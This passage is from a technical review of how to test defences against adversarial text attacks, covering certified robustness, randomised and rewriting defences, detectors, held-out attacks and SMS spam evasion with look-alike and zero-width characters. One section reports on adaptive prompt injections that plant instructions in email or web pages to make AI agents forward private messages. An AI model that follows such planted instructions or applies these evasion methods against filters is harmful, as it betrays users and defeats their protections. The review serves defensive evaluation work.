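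Multiplying these figures by clean accuracy converts them to shares of all texts. The table shows the converted figures for PWWS, assuming that the GBM results use the same denominator, as the stated definition implies. Each cell gives GBM first, then S-GBT.

| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Under PWWS, texts first classified correctly | Under PWWS, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDB | 90.2 → 79.4% | 76.3 → 80.3% | 68.8 → 63.8% |
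| BiLSTM, IMDB | 89.6 → 88.4% | 76.8 → 86.1% | 68.8 → 76.1% |
| CNN, Yahoo | 72.8 → 63.3% | 66.2 → 88.6% | 48.2 → 56.1% |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo | 73.0 → 66.4% | 67.0 → 88.0% | 48.9 → 58.4% |

S-GBT still improves on GBM by 7 to 10 points in three of the four cases, but it does worse for the CNN on IMDB, both under this attack and under the other two. Small differences in these results are not very reliable. In a separate study of settings, the best scores under PWWS on IMDB were 82.0% for the BiLSTM and 86.1% for the CNN, compared with 86.1% and 80.3% in the main results.

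For the BiLSTM, Bouri and colleagues compute the bound only for the last step in each direction. To certify a swap early in a review, they would have to carry the bound through all the steps in between, and it would probably loosen along the way, as intervals do.

### Certificates from random copies

Neither kind of bound has been practical for a model as large as BERT. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by treating the classifier as a black box, classifying many randomly altered copies of a text and taking a vote. The certificate depends on how far an attacker's change can shift the vote.

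Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, replaced every word in each copy with a random choice from a set of up to 100 related words. Suppose an attacker changes "good" to "decent", and 98 of the 100 possible replacements are the same for both words. Then at least 98% of the random copies are equally likely before and after the attack, so each class's share of the vote can move by at most 2 percentage points. If the attacker changes several words, the overlaps multiply. With overlaps q₁, q₂, … at the changed positions, the largest possible shift is

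q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × …

The right class may lose up to q and its closest rival may gain up to q, so the answer is safe if the right class leads by more than 2q. With ten changed words and overlaps of 0.98, q is 0.18 and the lead must exceed 0.37. With a hundred such words, 2q is 1.73, which is impossible to exceed because a lead is at most 1. Long reviews can still get certificates because many words have exactly the same set as all their synonyms, so their overlap is 1.

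With a CNN on IMDB, increasing the size of the sets from 20 words to 100 raised certified accuracy from 65.6% to 81.2%, while clean accuracy fell slightly, from 88.5% to 88.1%. Sets of 1,000 words lowered certified accuracy to 65.1% and clean accuracy to 67.5%. With BERT, certified accuracy reached 87.35%. The method estimates the vote from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%.

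SAFER still needs the attacker's synonym list. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, removed that requirement with RanMASK, which hides a random selection of words in each copy. Its certificate covers any change to at most d words, including misspellings and words on nobody's list. If a text has h words and each copy leaves k of them visible, the probability that a copy shows at least one altered word is

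Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k)/C(h, k),

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from h. Copies that hide all the altered words are the same before and after the attack. If p is the right class's share of the vote, the answer is therefore safe when p − Δ > 0.5. Take a news item of 43 words with four visible in each copy and p = 0.95. For five altered words, Δ is 0.40, and 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, so the certificate holds. For six, Δ is 0.46, and it fails.

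Zeng and colleagues use a looser condition, p − βΔ > 0.5, where β is the share of right answers among the copies that show an altered word. They set β equal to p, which extends the certificate in this example to six words. This is an approximation based on altering words at random positions. An attacker would choose the most informative words, and the model is right more often than average on copies that show those words, so the true β may be higher than p. Setting β to 1 gives a strict proof.

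With 90% of words hidden, RanMASK certified at least half of the AG News texts against any change to five words, at 91.1% clean accuracy. On SST-2, the equivalent figure was only two words, and clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 83.3%, because the sentiment of a short review often depends on one or two words that the mask may hide. A certificate against any two-word change is also a problem for sentiment because it covers replacing "superb" with "dreadful", which may make the original label wrong. This matters less for topic labels, which depend on many words.

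*MaskPure* (2024), a related method, reports certificates for two words on AG News with 60% of words hidden, the same number as RanMASK at that rate. *RobustMask* (2025) extends random masking to models that rank search results.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, return to a synonym list but sort it by similarity. Replacing a word with its closest synonym costs 1, with the next closest 2, and so on, and the certificate limits the total cost. With a list of 50 synonyms per word and votes of 95% and 5% for the top two classes, their formula gives a limit of

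−10 × ln(1 − 0.95 + 0.05) ≈ 23.

An attacker could then replace 23 words with their closest synonyms, or one word with its 23rd-closest synonym, without changing the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues also derive separate certificates for reordering, inserting and deleting words. On AG News with BERT and the lowest noise level, they report 92.8% certified accuracy for substitution, compared with 92.0% for SAFER. They do not state the minimum limit a text needed to count as certified. In their graphs, certified accuracy declines as the required limit rises and then drops abruptly to zero.

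Certificates also reveal defences that disrupt an attack without making the model more robust. With only 5% of words hidden and voting across the masked copies, RanMASK kept 68.6% accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, but the number of words it could certify was close to zero. When Li and colleagues averaged the copies' scores instead of voting, accuracy fell to 21.5%, barely above the undefended model's 19.1%.

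### When the attacker uses another list

The same benchmark provides the clearest measurement of a mismatch between the defender's and attacker's synonym lists. Li and colleagues gave SAFER, DNE and ASCC either the attacker's list or a different one, again with BERT on AG News.

| Attack | Undefended | SAFER, same list | SAFER, different list | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 19.1% | 46.6% | 31.8% | 46% |
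| TextBugger | 23.5% | 55.4% | 41.2% | 55% |

SAFER lost about half of its benefit, a similar share to ASCC and DNE, which offer no certificates. The benefit was measured as accuracy under attack, using a version of SAFER that averages scores, but the certificate applies to the version that takes a vote. The experiment therefore measures how much practical protection depends on the list, not how many certified predictions an unlisted word can change.

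Changing the attack as well as the list makes the result harder to interpret. Zeng and colleagues gave SAFER the synonym table that TextFooler uses, then attacked it with BERT-Attack, which generates its own replacements. SAFER's gain over the undefended model fell from 20.5 points to 12.7. RanMASK's gain also fell, from 41.7 points to 22.0, even though RanMASK uses no list that an attacker could avoid. Some of the drop in SAFER's gain must therefore come from differences between the attacks.

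The results for interval training in the tests by Bouri and colleagues are more encouraging. Their three attacks take words from three different sources, and the defender's list comes from a fourth. The interval-trained CNN on IMDB still kept 75.9% or 76.0% accuracy under all three attacks, while the undefended model kept less than 3%. Training against one list may have made the network less sensitive to other words too. But the tests don't include an attack that uses the defender's own list, so we can't calculate how much accuracy the model loses when the attacker uses words from other sources.

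Defenses that do without a list are not always more robust. In the benchmark, RanMASK beat SAFER with the mismatched list on AG News under TextFooler, by 37.9% to 31.8%, but lost on IMDB, by 22.0% to 39.5%. The benchmark let attackers change about 13 words in an average AG News text and about 21 in an average IMDB review, far more than the five words that RanMASK could certify for a typical news item. Attacks could therefore fall outside RanMASK's guarantee by changing too many words, whichever words they used.

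Certificates for substitution also do not cover other edits. Zhang and colleagues gave SAFER texts that had fooled an undefended BERT on AG News. SAFER certified the right answer for 93.2% of the texts with substituted words. Its accuracy without a certificate was 77.8% on texts with inserted synonyms and 55.8% on texts with deleted words. The attacks did not target SAFER, so a direct attack would probably do more damage.

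A tester can measure the cost of a mismatch on certified texts more directly:

1. Compute certificates with the defender's list and keep the texts that are both certified and correctly classified.
2. Attack those texts with words from another source, and check that the successful attacks preserve the label.
3. Confirm that every success uses at least one change outside the certified set. If one doesn't, there is an error in the certificate or the program, apart from the small failure rate that smoothing allows.
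4. Merge the two lists and recompute the certificates without retraining the model. The fall in certified accuracy shows how much of the guarantee depended on the shorter list.

In the three-word example, step 4 lowers the bound from 0.2 to −0.1 and removes the certificate. A text can also lose its certificate in step 4 when the attack in step 2 failed, either because the attack missed a harmful combination or because the bounds are loose.

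### Certificates on new data

The tester computes a certificate for each new text without assuming that the text resembles the training data, so a certificate is as valid for a restaurant review as for a film review. But it guarantees only that the answer will stay the same under the allowed substitutions, and on unfamiliar data the answer is more likely to be wrong. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so if clean accuracy falls to 75%, certified accuracy is at most 75%.

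The share of correct answers with certificates may also fall, because a model is likely to have more narrow margins on unfamiliar text, and these are easier to overturn. Jia and colleagues' interval-trained CNN initially had more than 70% confidence in the right answer in only 14% of the cases where the genetic attack fooled it. Longer texts also give an attacker more words to change, which widens the intervals and increases the possible shift in SAFER's vote.

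Missing words have the opposite effect on the score. If the list has no entry for the first word in the three-word example, its weight stays at 1.2 and the lower bound rises from 0.2 to

1.2 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 1.0.

When fewer words in the new data have listed substitutes, the certificate is easier to obtain, but an attacker can still flip the answer with an unlisted synonym. The certified share can therefore stay stable or even rise while protection falls. Testers should report it together with the share of words that have at least one listed substitute and the average number of substitutes per word.

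Published results show how much certified accuracy varies between collections, but not how much it falls when a model's data change. With a CNN, SAFER certified 81.2% of IMDB reviews but only 24.9% of Amazon product reviews, and RanMASK's typical limit was five words on AG News and two on SST-2. The researchers trained a separate model for each collection. Neither they nor Jia, Zhang and their colleagues trained a model on one source and certified it on another, and none of them measured how well the word list covers a new source.

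## Adapting the attack to defences that randomise, rewrite or screen the input

Some defences leave the classifier almost unchanged and process the text before the classifier outputs a label. They swap words at random, rewrite the text to undo an attacker's changes, or flag suspicious texts. Few offer certificates, so nearly everything known about their robustness comes from attacks. Standard attacks are poor tests of these defences because they rely on the same text always getting the same score and stop as soon as the classifier errs, even if a detector would have caught the text.

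### Random substitution and voting

*Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (Wang and Wang, 2020) introduced RSE, which replaces randomly chosen words with random synonyms. During training, each epoch uses a new random version of every text. To classify a text, RSE generates one new random version and passes only that version to the classifier. If an attacker has changed "good" to "decent", RSE may change the word again before classification.

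Wang and Wang attacked 1,000 texts from each of three collections. Their results for a CNN on IMDB were:

| Attack | Undefended | RSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Random synonym swaps | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| PWWS | 13.5% | 81.2% |

PWWS lowers the undefended model's accuracy by 74 points, and random swaps lower it by 10. Against RSE the drops are 6.6 and 4.8 points, so choosing the swaps carefully hardly helps the attacker. This is a warning sign, though not proof, that the search has lost its guidance, since a careful search would also find little against a truly robust model. Jia and colleagues trained a CNN on reviews with randomly substituted words but did not randomise its input at test time, and its accuracy under attack was only 35.2%. The attacks differ, but the gap between this figure and RSE's accuracy suggests that much of RSE's score comes from the randomness at test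 time.

*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) introduces RS&V, which uses a vote to make a classifier's answer more stable. RS&V makes 25 random copies of each text and adds up the classifier's raw scores for them. In each copy of a news item, it replaces 60% of the words, leaving out the most common ones. If the vote disagrees with the classifier's answer on the submitted text, RS&V flags the text and gives the voted answer instead. The idea is that an attack depends on several word swaps working together, and random changes break up the combination. With a CNN on AG News, RS&V raised accuracy on texts made by the PWWS attack from 37.1% to 85.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 91.3%. But the attack targeted only the classifier and was not designed to beat the vote.

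### Averaging out the noise

Suppose a swap lowers the probability of the correct class by 0.02 on average, but the random substitutions make each score vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. An attacker who compares one score before the swap with one after it sees a difference whose own standard deviation is

0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.071.

The real effect is less than a third of that, and if the noise follows a bell curve, the comparison points the wrong way about 39% of the time. With n repetitions of each text, the standard deviation of the difference is

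0.05 × √(2/n).

After 100 repetitions the noise is 0.007. The effect is nearly three times as large, and the comparison is wrong only about once in 400 times. The swap was just as harmful with fewer repetitions, but the attack couldn't distinguish its effect from the noise.

Averaging over 100 random draws takes a hundred times as many queries, so a greedy attack that needed 1,000 would now need 100,000. A service that limits queries may be safe from this, unless the attacker can build a copy of the defence and do the averaging there. A tester who runs the defence's code can reduce the number of runs by using the same random draws, where possible, for both versions of a text being compared, which cancels some of the noise.

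Randomness can also make a defence look weaker than it is. If a defended model gives a wrong answer to some text 2% of the time, an attack that submits 200 similar versions has a

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

chance of seeing at least one wrong answer. A standard attack would stop there and record a success, although the text it found would usually fail if the attacker sent it again. The tester should submit each final text many times with new random draws and report how often the answer is wrong.

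### An attack on the whole pipeline

Wang and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the attack queried the classifier and the detector together. They also tested FGWS, an older detector that replaces rare words with their most common synonyms and checks whether the classifier's output changes. In each pair of figures below, the first is accuracy when the attack targeted only the classifier, and the second is accuracy when it targeted both.

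| Attack | Undefended | FGWS | Share of the gain kept | RS&V | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 43.6% | 76.2 → 48.3% | 14% | 84.1 → 83.3% | 98% |
| PWWS | 37.1% | 75.8 → 45.4% | 21% | 85.1 → 81.4% | 92% |
| PSO | 36.4% | 76.2 → 42.7% | 16% | 86.8 → 84.8% | 96% |
| HLA (sees only the final answer) | 41.9% | 80.0 → 50.9% | 24% | 88.1 → 89.4% | 103% |

(The table leaves out TextFooler because the paper gives two different scores for the undefended model, 24.8% and 34.8%.)

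FGWS lost about four fifths of its benefit when the attack had access to the defended model's outputs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attack simply switched to common words, which FGWS leaves alone. RS&V lost almost none of its benefit, which they attribute to its randomness making good swaps harder to find. If so, RS&V may be less robust than this result suggests, because an attacker can remove that randomness by averaging scores over repeated queries, and they report no averaging in the attack. However, RS&V already averages over 25 randomised copies, which cuts the noise to a fifth of that from a single copy. The attacks may therefore have had fairly accurate scores, and some of the robustness may be real. Repeating the attack with averaged scores on a few hundred texts would largely settle the question.

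### Rewriting and denoising

Instead of random changes, a defence can try to restore the original text. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, trained a language model called ATINTER to do this. They ran TextFooler on the training texts and saved every intermediate version, from the first swap to the last. If x̂₁, x̂₂, …, x̂ₖ are those versions of a text x, and T is the rewriter, the training goal is

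T(x̂ᵢ) = x for every i, and T(x) = x.

The second condition teaches the rewriter to leave ordinary text alone. The classifier itself needs no retraining.

ATINTER's results for BERT, converted from success rates to accuracy under attack, vary widely:

| Data | TextFooler, undefended | TextFooler, ATINTER | BAE, undefended | BAE, ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 4.4% | 22.1% | 31.3% | 31.5% |
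| MNLI | 0.9% | 13.4% | 16.1% | 16.9% |
| AG News | 17.3% | 69.1% | 80.5% | 82.7% |

The rewriter lowered clean accuracy by half a point or less. It helped little against BAE, probably because it had learned to undo TextFooler's swaps, while BAE takes its words from BERT. An attacker who knew how the rewriter had been trained would try words from BERT first. On SST-2, the share of correct answers that survived attack, averaged over five attacks, rose from 21.9% with a 60-million-parameter rewriter to 45.9% with a 3-billion-parameter one.

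The attacks queried the rewriter and classifier together, but nobody adapted them to the rewriter. Gupta and colleagues argue that ATINTER would be hard to attack, since an attacker never sees the rewriter's own scores and can't easily steer its output with small changes. They add that they did not explore this and advise users to check. The first argument is weak, because a black-box attack needs only the final scores. The second is stronger, because if the rewriter changes a swapped word back to the original, the final score stays the same and a greedy search gives the attacker no information about which further swap might succeed. A fair test would therefore include searches that try several swaps at once.

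*Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) uses a large language model to rewrite the input, with one prompt for paraphrasing and one for summarising. The paraphrasing prompt specifies neutral, standard sentences that keep the meaning but avoid "distinctive writing styles" and "rhetorical embellishments". This may remove an attacker's odd word choices, but the style of a film review often conveys part of its verdict. Rewriting "gloriously silly" as "not serious" would change the label even if nobody had attacked the text. The tester should always check the label on the text the attacker submitted, and count it against the defence if rewriting changes that label.

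Other defences borrow from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *MaskPure* hides random words and has a language model fill the gaps before the classifier reads the text, which also works against changes to single characters. DiffuseDef, from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, removes noise from the vectors inside the model instead:

1. The encoder, such as BERT, turns the text into a set of vectors h.
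2. DiffuseDef adds a little random noise to h, separately for each of ten copies.
3. A small network estimates the noise in each copy and subtracts it, five times over.
4. The classifier reads the average of the ten cleaned copies.

The small network learns from ordinary texts alone. In training it sees

hₜ = √a × h + √(1 − a) × ε,

where ε is random noise and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains, and it has to guess ε. The assumption is that an attacker's swaps shift h in a way that resembles such noise, so that the network removes the shift too.

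BERT's accuracy on 1,000 AG News texts under TextFooler, averaged over five random seeds, was 10.2% without a defence, 54.7% with FreeLB++ training, and 84.5% with DiffuseDef added. Clean accuracy stayed at about 95%. With DiffuseDef, accuracy was similar under the other two black-box attacks (86.0% and 84.6%), although FreeLB++ alone did 10 points worse under BERT-Attack than under TextFooler. Li and colleagues give two reasons for the improvement. DiffuseDef's cleaning brings the vectors of attacked texts closer to those of the originals, which would help against any attack. It also makes the vulnerable words harder for an attack to find, but an adaptive attack might overcome that.

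DiffuseDef also tests two published white-box attacks, T-PGD and SemAttack, and reports an improvement against them. A white-box attack built for DiffuseDef would follow the gradient back through all five cleaning steps and average it over many noise draws. This need not take much compute, since the cleaning network has only one layer.

### What the diffusion survey found

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, June 2026) reviews fifty papers on diffusion models in attacks and defences. Four present defences that involve text. DiffuseDef, MaskPure and an earlier method that masks and refills words protect text classifiers, while CoDefend protects models that read images together with text. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no published adaptive diffusion-based attack that had broken any of the four, and no attacker who had backpropagated through the cleaning step.

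This is missing evidence, so it can't be read as success or failure. A defence may be unbroken because it is strong or because nobody has tried to break it. The finding is also narrow, because an adaptive attack on DiffuseDef doesn't need a diffusion model. An ordinary word search that averages its scores would be enough.

Results on images give some reason for doubt. DiffPure cleans images in much the same way, and Alotaibi and Ahmed report that an attack through its full cleaning process cut accuracy by 20% on one standard dataset and 10% on another. The loss was serious but not a collapse, and it may not carry over to text, where an attacker has to choose real words. *MaskPure* is also better placed than the others because it can certify some of its answers.

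### Detectors

*RTD-Guard*, from March 2026, detects altered text without trying to restore it. It uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another model had swapped. Attackers also swap words, so ELECTRA can look for their changes without further training. RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious words or word fragments, runs the classifier again, and flags the text if the confidence in the original answer changes by more than about 0.3.

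In one of the paper's examples, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an email scam. The classifier's answer changed from science and technology, with 97% confidence, to world news, with 54%. After masking, the classifier returned to science and technology with 96% confidence, leaving at most 4% for world news. Confidence in world news had fallen by at least 50 percentage points, so RTD-Guard flagged the text.

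When set to falsely flag 10% of ordinary texts, RTD-Guard detected 96.3% to 100% of attacked texts across three datasets and four attacks. The paper's threat model lets the attacker query only the classifier, and the attacks targeted BERT alone, without trying to evade the detector.

The paper argues that adversarial texts are fragile by nature because they lie just beyond the point where the classifier's answer flips, as the 54% confidence in the example suggests. But they lie there because standard attacks stop at the first flip. An attack that kept searching might find texts that the classifier misjudges with more confidence, and that still fool it when a few words are missing. Such texts may be rare, but testing that requires an attack that searches for them.

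When a detector rejects suspicious texts, an attack succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the text and the detector fails to flag it. Suppose a standard attack flips 800 of a classifier's 900 correct answers, and the detector catches 780 of them. The success rate is 20/900, or about 2%, but no one knows how many of the 780 the attack could have got past the detector if it had continued modifying them. If the defence corrects the answer instead of rejecting the text, as RS&V does, the attack succeeds if the final answer is wrong.

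Clean accuracy should count false alarms as errors. If a classifier is right on 92.5% of ordinary texts and the detector rejects 10% of those texts regardless of whether the classifier was right, the pipeline correctly handles only 83%. False alarms also matter a great deal when attacks are rare. Among 10,000 messages of which 100 are attacks, a detector that catches 97.5% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary messages would flag about 98 attacks and 990 ordinary messages, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real.

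### Screening for malicious instructions

Researchers have tested detectors much more rigorously in a neighbouring field, the defence of AI agents that read email or web pages. An attacker can plant instructions in that text, such as an order to forward private messages, and a screening program tries to find and remove them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in Google DeepMind's experience of defending its own model, small changes to an attack can defeat many defences that do well on a fixed set of attacks.

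*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, August 2026) compared a fixed attack with one that repeatedly reworded its instructions in response to how each defended agent behaved. The paper's own detector, CAD, assesses each sentence by how well it fits the user's request and the surrounding text. The table gives attack success rates on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for agents.

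| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 52.5% |
| Segment | 53.8% | 22.9% |
| DataFilter | 12.8% | 33.8% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| CAD | 0.0% | 8.0% |

PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through more than a quarter of the adaptive ones. CAD held up much better. Against Segment, and against the agent with no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the fixed one, so the adaptive search was weak in those cases, and the true success rate against Segment is at least 53.8%. Someone who read only the adaptive column would rank Segment above DataFilter.

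Liu and colleagues then tried to strengthen CAD by adding reworded malicious instructions to its training data. A language model wrote the paraphrases without checking whether they fooled the detector, so they were far weaker than the adaptive attack. After this training, CAD could still reduce the adaptive attack's success on AgentDojo to zero with a modest loss of useful work. The loss was almost zero for banking tasks but steep for software development on GitHub.

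This is more encouraging than the results for word substitution, where little of A2T's protection on short film reviews carried over to TextFooler. Paraphrases may cover more of an attacker's options than single-word swaps do, but the tasks are so different that this is a guess. Unlike a film review with a few synonyms swapped in, a planted instruction also gives a detector something stable to look for, because it has to remain an instruction that the agent will follow.

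### Honest text from a new source

Several of these defences treat unfamiliar text as a sign of attack. That works as long as honest texts resemble the training data, and it becomes a problem when they come from somewhere else. GenFighter, which Islam, Serra and Jajodia (2024), in *GenFighter*, introduced, is the clearest case. It starts by fitting a statistical model to the classifier's internal vectors for the training texts, and this model scores how typical any text is. A new text then goes through these steps:

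1. A language model writes several paraphrases.
2. GenFighter scores the text and its paraphrases and keeps the most typical ones.
3. If these score below a threshold, it paraphrases them again, for a limited number of rounds.
4. The classifier reads the versions that remain, and the more typical ones count for more in the final answer.

On AG News with RoBERTa, GenFighter raised accuracy under TextFooler from 49.6% to 79.7%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. The paraphraser alone reached 59.7%, so the search for typical wording contributed two thirds of the gain. Against BERT-Attack, accuracy rose less, from 58.3% to 65.8%. Texts made against the undefended model fooled GenFighter less often than direct attacks did; the reverse would have been a warning sign. But Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes successful attacks look unlike the training data, and that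 someone may find successful attacks that resemble it.

GenFighter sets its threshold at a percentile of the training scores. In experiments, it began to improve against PWWS only above the 30th percentile, where 30% of the training texts count as atypical. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, and texts from a new source score one standard deviation lower on average, with the same spread. About 68% of them would then fall below the threshold, or 93% if they scored two standard deviations lower. GenFighter would keep paraphrasing these unattacked texts until they looked more like the training data or it reached its limit on rounds.

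Paraphrasing could help or hurt when a film-review classifier receives a restaurant review. The paraphrases might replace an unfamiliar phrase with one the classifier knows, or they might lose the detail that made the review negative. Islam and colleagues tested GenFighter on the collections it had trained on, so the small loss of clean accuracy they report doesn't show which effect would be larger on unfamiliar text. They warn that synonyms can alter the meaning of scientific claims, where exact terms matter.

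No published study appears to have measured how often a detector of word-substitution attacks flags unaltered text from a new source. The known false-alarm rates, such as RTD-Guard's 10%, were measured on text from the same datasets as the rest of the test. The two pieces of indirect evidence conflict.

In ATINTER, Gupta and colleagues took a rewriter trained on SST-2 film reviews and used it on AG News without retraining. Clean accuracy fell only from 94.2% to 93.1%, but the rewriter provided only about 22% of the gain in protection that one trained on news had achieved. On MR, another collection of film reviews, the SST-2 rewriter did better than one trained on MR itself, probably because SST-2 has far more training texts. In both tests, the classifiers had been trained on the new dataset, so only the rewriter was working outside its training data.

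Liu and colleagues repeated their agent tests on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark with tools and tasks that were not in CAD's training data. With no attack present, the undefended agent completed 46.7% of the tasks. It completed 36.7% with CAD, 20.0% with PIGuard, and none with the detector ProtectAI, although it had completed 47.4% with ProtectAI on AgentDojo. AgentDyn's tasks are also longer, which gives a detector more chances to block a needed document by mistake. If a detector wrongly blocks 5% of documents and a task needs ten of them, the chance that all ten get through is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

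A tester can measure the false-alarm rate without running an attack. The detector's threshold has to stay where it was on the original data, because no one will adjust it when the incoming text starts to change. The tester runs unattacked texts from the new source through the pipeline and records the share it flags, the share it alters, and the accuracy with and without the defence. If the false-alarm rate has risen and the tester resets the threshold to bring it back to 10%, the old catch rate no longer applies and the tester has to run the attacks again.

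## Testing against kinds of attack left out of training

Testing a defence against held-out attacks, which are kinds of attack the defender deliberately leaves out of training, takes less work than running an adaptive attack. The test shows whether the defence generalises beyond the kinds of attack used in training.

### The held-out protocol

1. Sort the available attacks into families by mechanism, such as swapping words, misspelling them, replacing letters with look-alikes, or inserting new text.
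2. Train one model on some of the families. Keep the others out of everything, including the choice of settings.
3. Train another model on all the families, with the same settings and the same number of attacked texts. Otherwise it may do better just because it has seen more examples.
4. Attack both models, and an undefended one, with the held-out families.

Let u, p and f be the accuracy of the undefended, partly trained and fully trained models under a held-out attack. The gap, f − p, is the cost of leaving that attack out of training. The partly trained model's share of the full gain is

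(p − u)/(f − u).

A tester needs both the gap and the missing share of the gain. If u is 95%, p is 96% and f is 97%, the gap is only one point, but that is half of the gain.

A held-out test is weaker than an adaptive one because nobody designs the attack around the defence. But it is closer to the conditions a deployed filter usually faces. Its makers train it on the attacks they know, and spammers who can't see its code or scores try others until something gets through. Every attack is held out for a defence that trains on no attacked texts, such as high-temperature training.

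### Phone apps and altered spam

In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) applied the protocol to spam text messages. They altered 300 spam messages in nine ways. Six of the changes are visible, such as adding a space inside a word, misspelling it or replacing it with a related word. The visible changes affect only words from a list of 500 common spam terms, never links or phone numbers. The other three changes are hidden and use zero-width characters, look-alike letters from other alphabets, or control characters that reverse the displayed order of text. Look-alike letters, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a", appear the same on a screen but have different codes.

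The team also tested which hidden changes survive being sent between real phones. Zero-width and look-alike characters survived, but reversing characters did not, so the latter are useful for probing a model but not a practical threat.

Mezo, an Android app that filters spam, caught 89.6% of the original messages but only 41.2% when letters were swapped for look-alikes. On iPhone, SMS Shield fell from 78.5% to 42.7% and VeroSMS from 79.3% to 40.4%. Replacing words did less harm, and all three apps still caught between 68% and 73%. The researchers recorded each app's results by hand, so they tested messages prepared in advance and did not use a program to search for the most damaging edit. The developers had six months' notice of the findings and did not reply.

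Salman and colleagues then trained their own BERT filter on a collection of 67,010 messages. They trained one version on ordinary messages, a second on ordinary messages plus spam altered in all the ways above, and a third on ordinary messages plus spam altered only with inserted letters and zero-width characters. The table shows the percentage of spam each version caught. For attacks left out of the third version's training, the last column gives that version's gain over the first as a share of the second version's gain.

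| Change to the message | Undefended | Trained on two | Trained on all | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 99.7 | 97.9 | |
| Inserted letter (in training) | 96.9 | 99.5 | 99.7 | |
| Zero-width characters (in training) | 94.9 | 98.7 | 94.6 | |
| Space inside a word | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 | 50% |
| Deleted letter | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 94% |
| Swapped letters | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 92% |
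| Similar symbol, such as "0" for "o" | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 111% |
| Replaced word | 97.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 118% |
| Reversing characters | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 | 66% |
| Look-alike letters | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 | 66% |

The gap between the partly and fully trained filters is at most 2.3 points for the five visible held-out changes and 19.8 points for look-alike letters. Salman and colleagues conclude that protection carries over almost completely within a family of attacks and poorly to attacks that work through character codes. Measuring the share of the possible gain suggests a less clear division. Training on two attacks brought only half of that gain against added spaces, which the team counts as a similar attack, and two thirds against look-alikes. The gaps for visible changes are small because the undefended filter had little to gain there, and 2.3 points is only about seven messages in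 300. For someone running a filter, though, the size of the gap matters more than the share, because the partly trained filter misses one look-alike message in five, compared with one in 200 for the fully trained filter.

The fully trained version's scores may be slightly inflated, because the paper says in one place that the altered messages used to train it came from the training set and in another that they came from the test set. For the partly trained version, the paper rules out any overlap with the 300 evaluation messages.

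A more serious problem is that the team altered only spam. A filter trained this way can learn to treat odd spelling or mixed alphabets as signs of spam, which would help against almost any character edit. The results fit this explanation, since the fully trained filter caught altered spam more often than unaltered spam in eight of the nine cases. Such a filter could also block a legitimate message that contains a typo or a Cyrillic name. A tester could check this by making the same edits to legitimate messages and counting the false alarms, but the reported results include no altered legitimate messages.

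### What fixed edits leave out

Most of these changes are fixed edits to characters, and even the word replacements are far milder than a word-substitution attack. The undefended BERT filter still caught 97.2% of the messages with a replaced word, whereas TextFooler fools BERT on most film reviews. One public spam filter caught 89.0% of messages after the team inserted letters, up from 78.3% before. An attack that searched for edits to fool that filter would have left unchanged the messages that already got past it.

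The team also tested the trained filters on messages prepared beforehand. The A2T experiments showed that a model can resist most prepared examples and still fail under direct attack. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) reports a similar limit in another SMS filter, where predefined edits barely changed the model's confidence in the examples shown. That result provides little evidence about what a search for more effective edits would find.

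### Newer spam, false alarms and voting

Salman and colleagues also ran their undefended BERT filter on Smishtank, a collection of fraudulent text messages published in 2024. The filter caught 910 of the 913 messages. The change of source was fairly mild, because the training data ran to 2024 and all but 61 of the new messages had a moderately close match among the spam in the team's own collection. The messages were unaltered and included no legitimate ones, so the test did not measure robustness to attack or false alarms.

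As with detectors, the share of flagged messages that are legitimate depends on how rare spam is. The fully trained filter catches 98.66% of spam and wrongly flags 0.82% of legitimate messages. If 5% of 10,000 messages are spam, it flags about 493 spam messages and 78 legitimate ones, so about 14% of the flagged messages are legitimate. The undefended filter has a false-alarm rate of 0.30% and would wrongly flag about 29. The increase in false alarms is one drawback of adversarial training, although clean accuracy on a balanced test set fell only from 99.33% to 98.93%.

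The team then combined filters so that a message counts as spam if any one of them flags it. A spammer has to fool all of them with the same message. The best combination joined the partly trained BERT to an LSTM and fastText, a simple and fast text classifier. The last column below shows the result of the same 5% calculation for each filter.

| Filter | Look-alike spam caught | Legitimate messages flagged | Flagged messages that are spam |
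|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, undefended | 41.3% | 0.30% | 95% |
| BERT, trained on all | 99.5% | 0.82% | 86% |
| Best three-filter combination | 88.6% | 2.94% | 64% |
| Seven filters without adversarial training | 85.0% | 11.36% | 32% |

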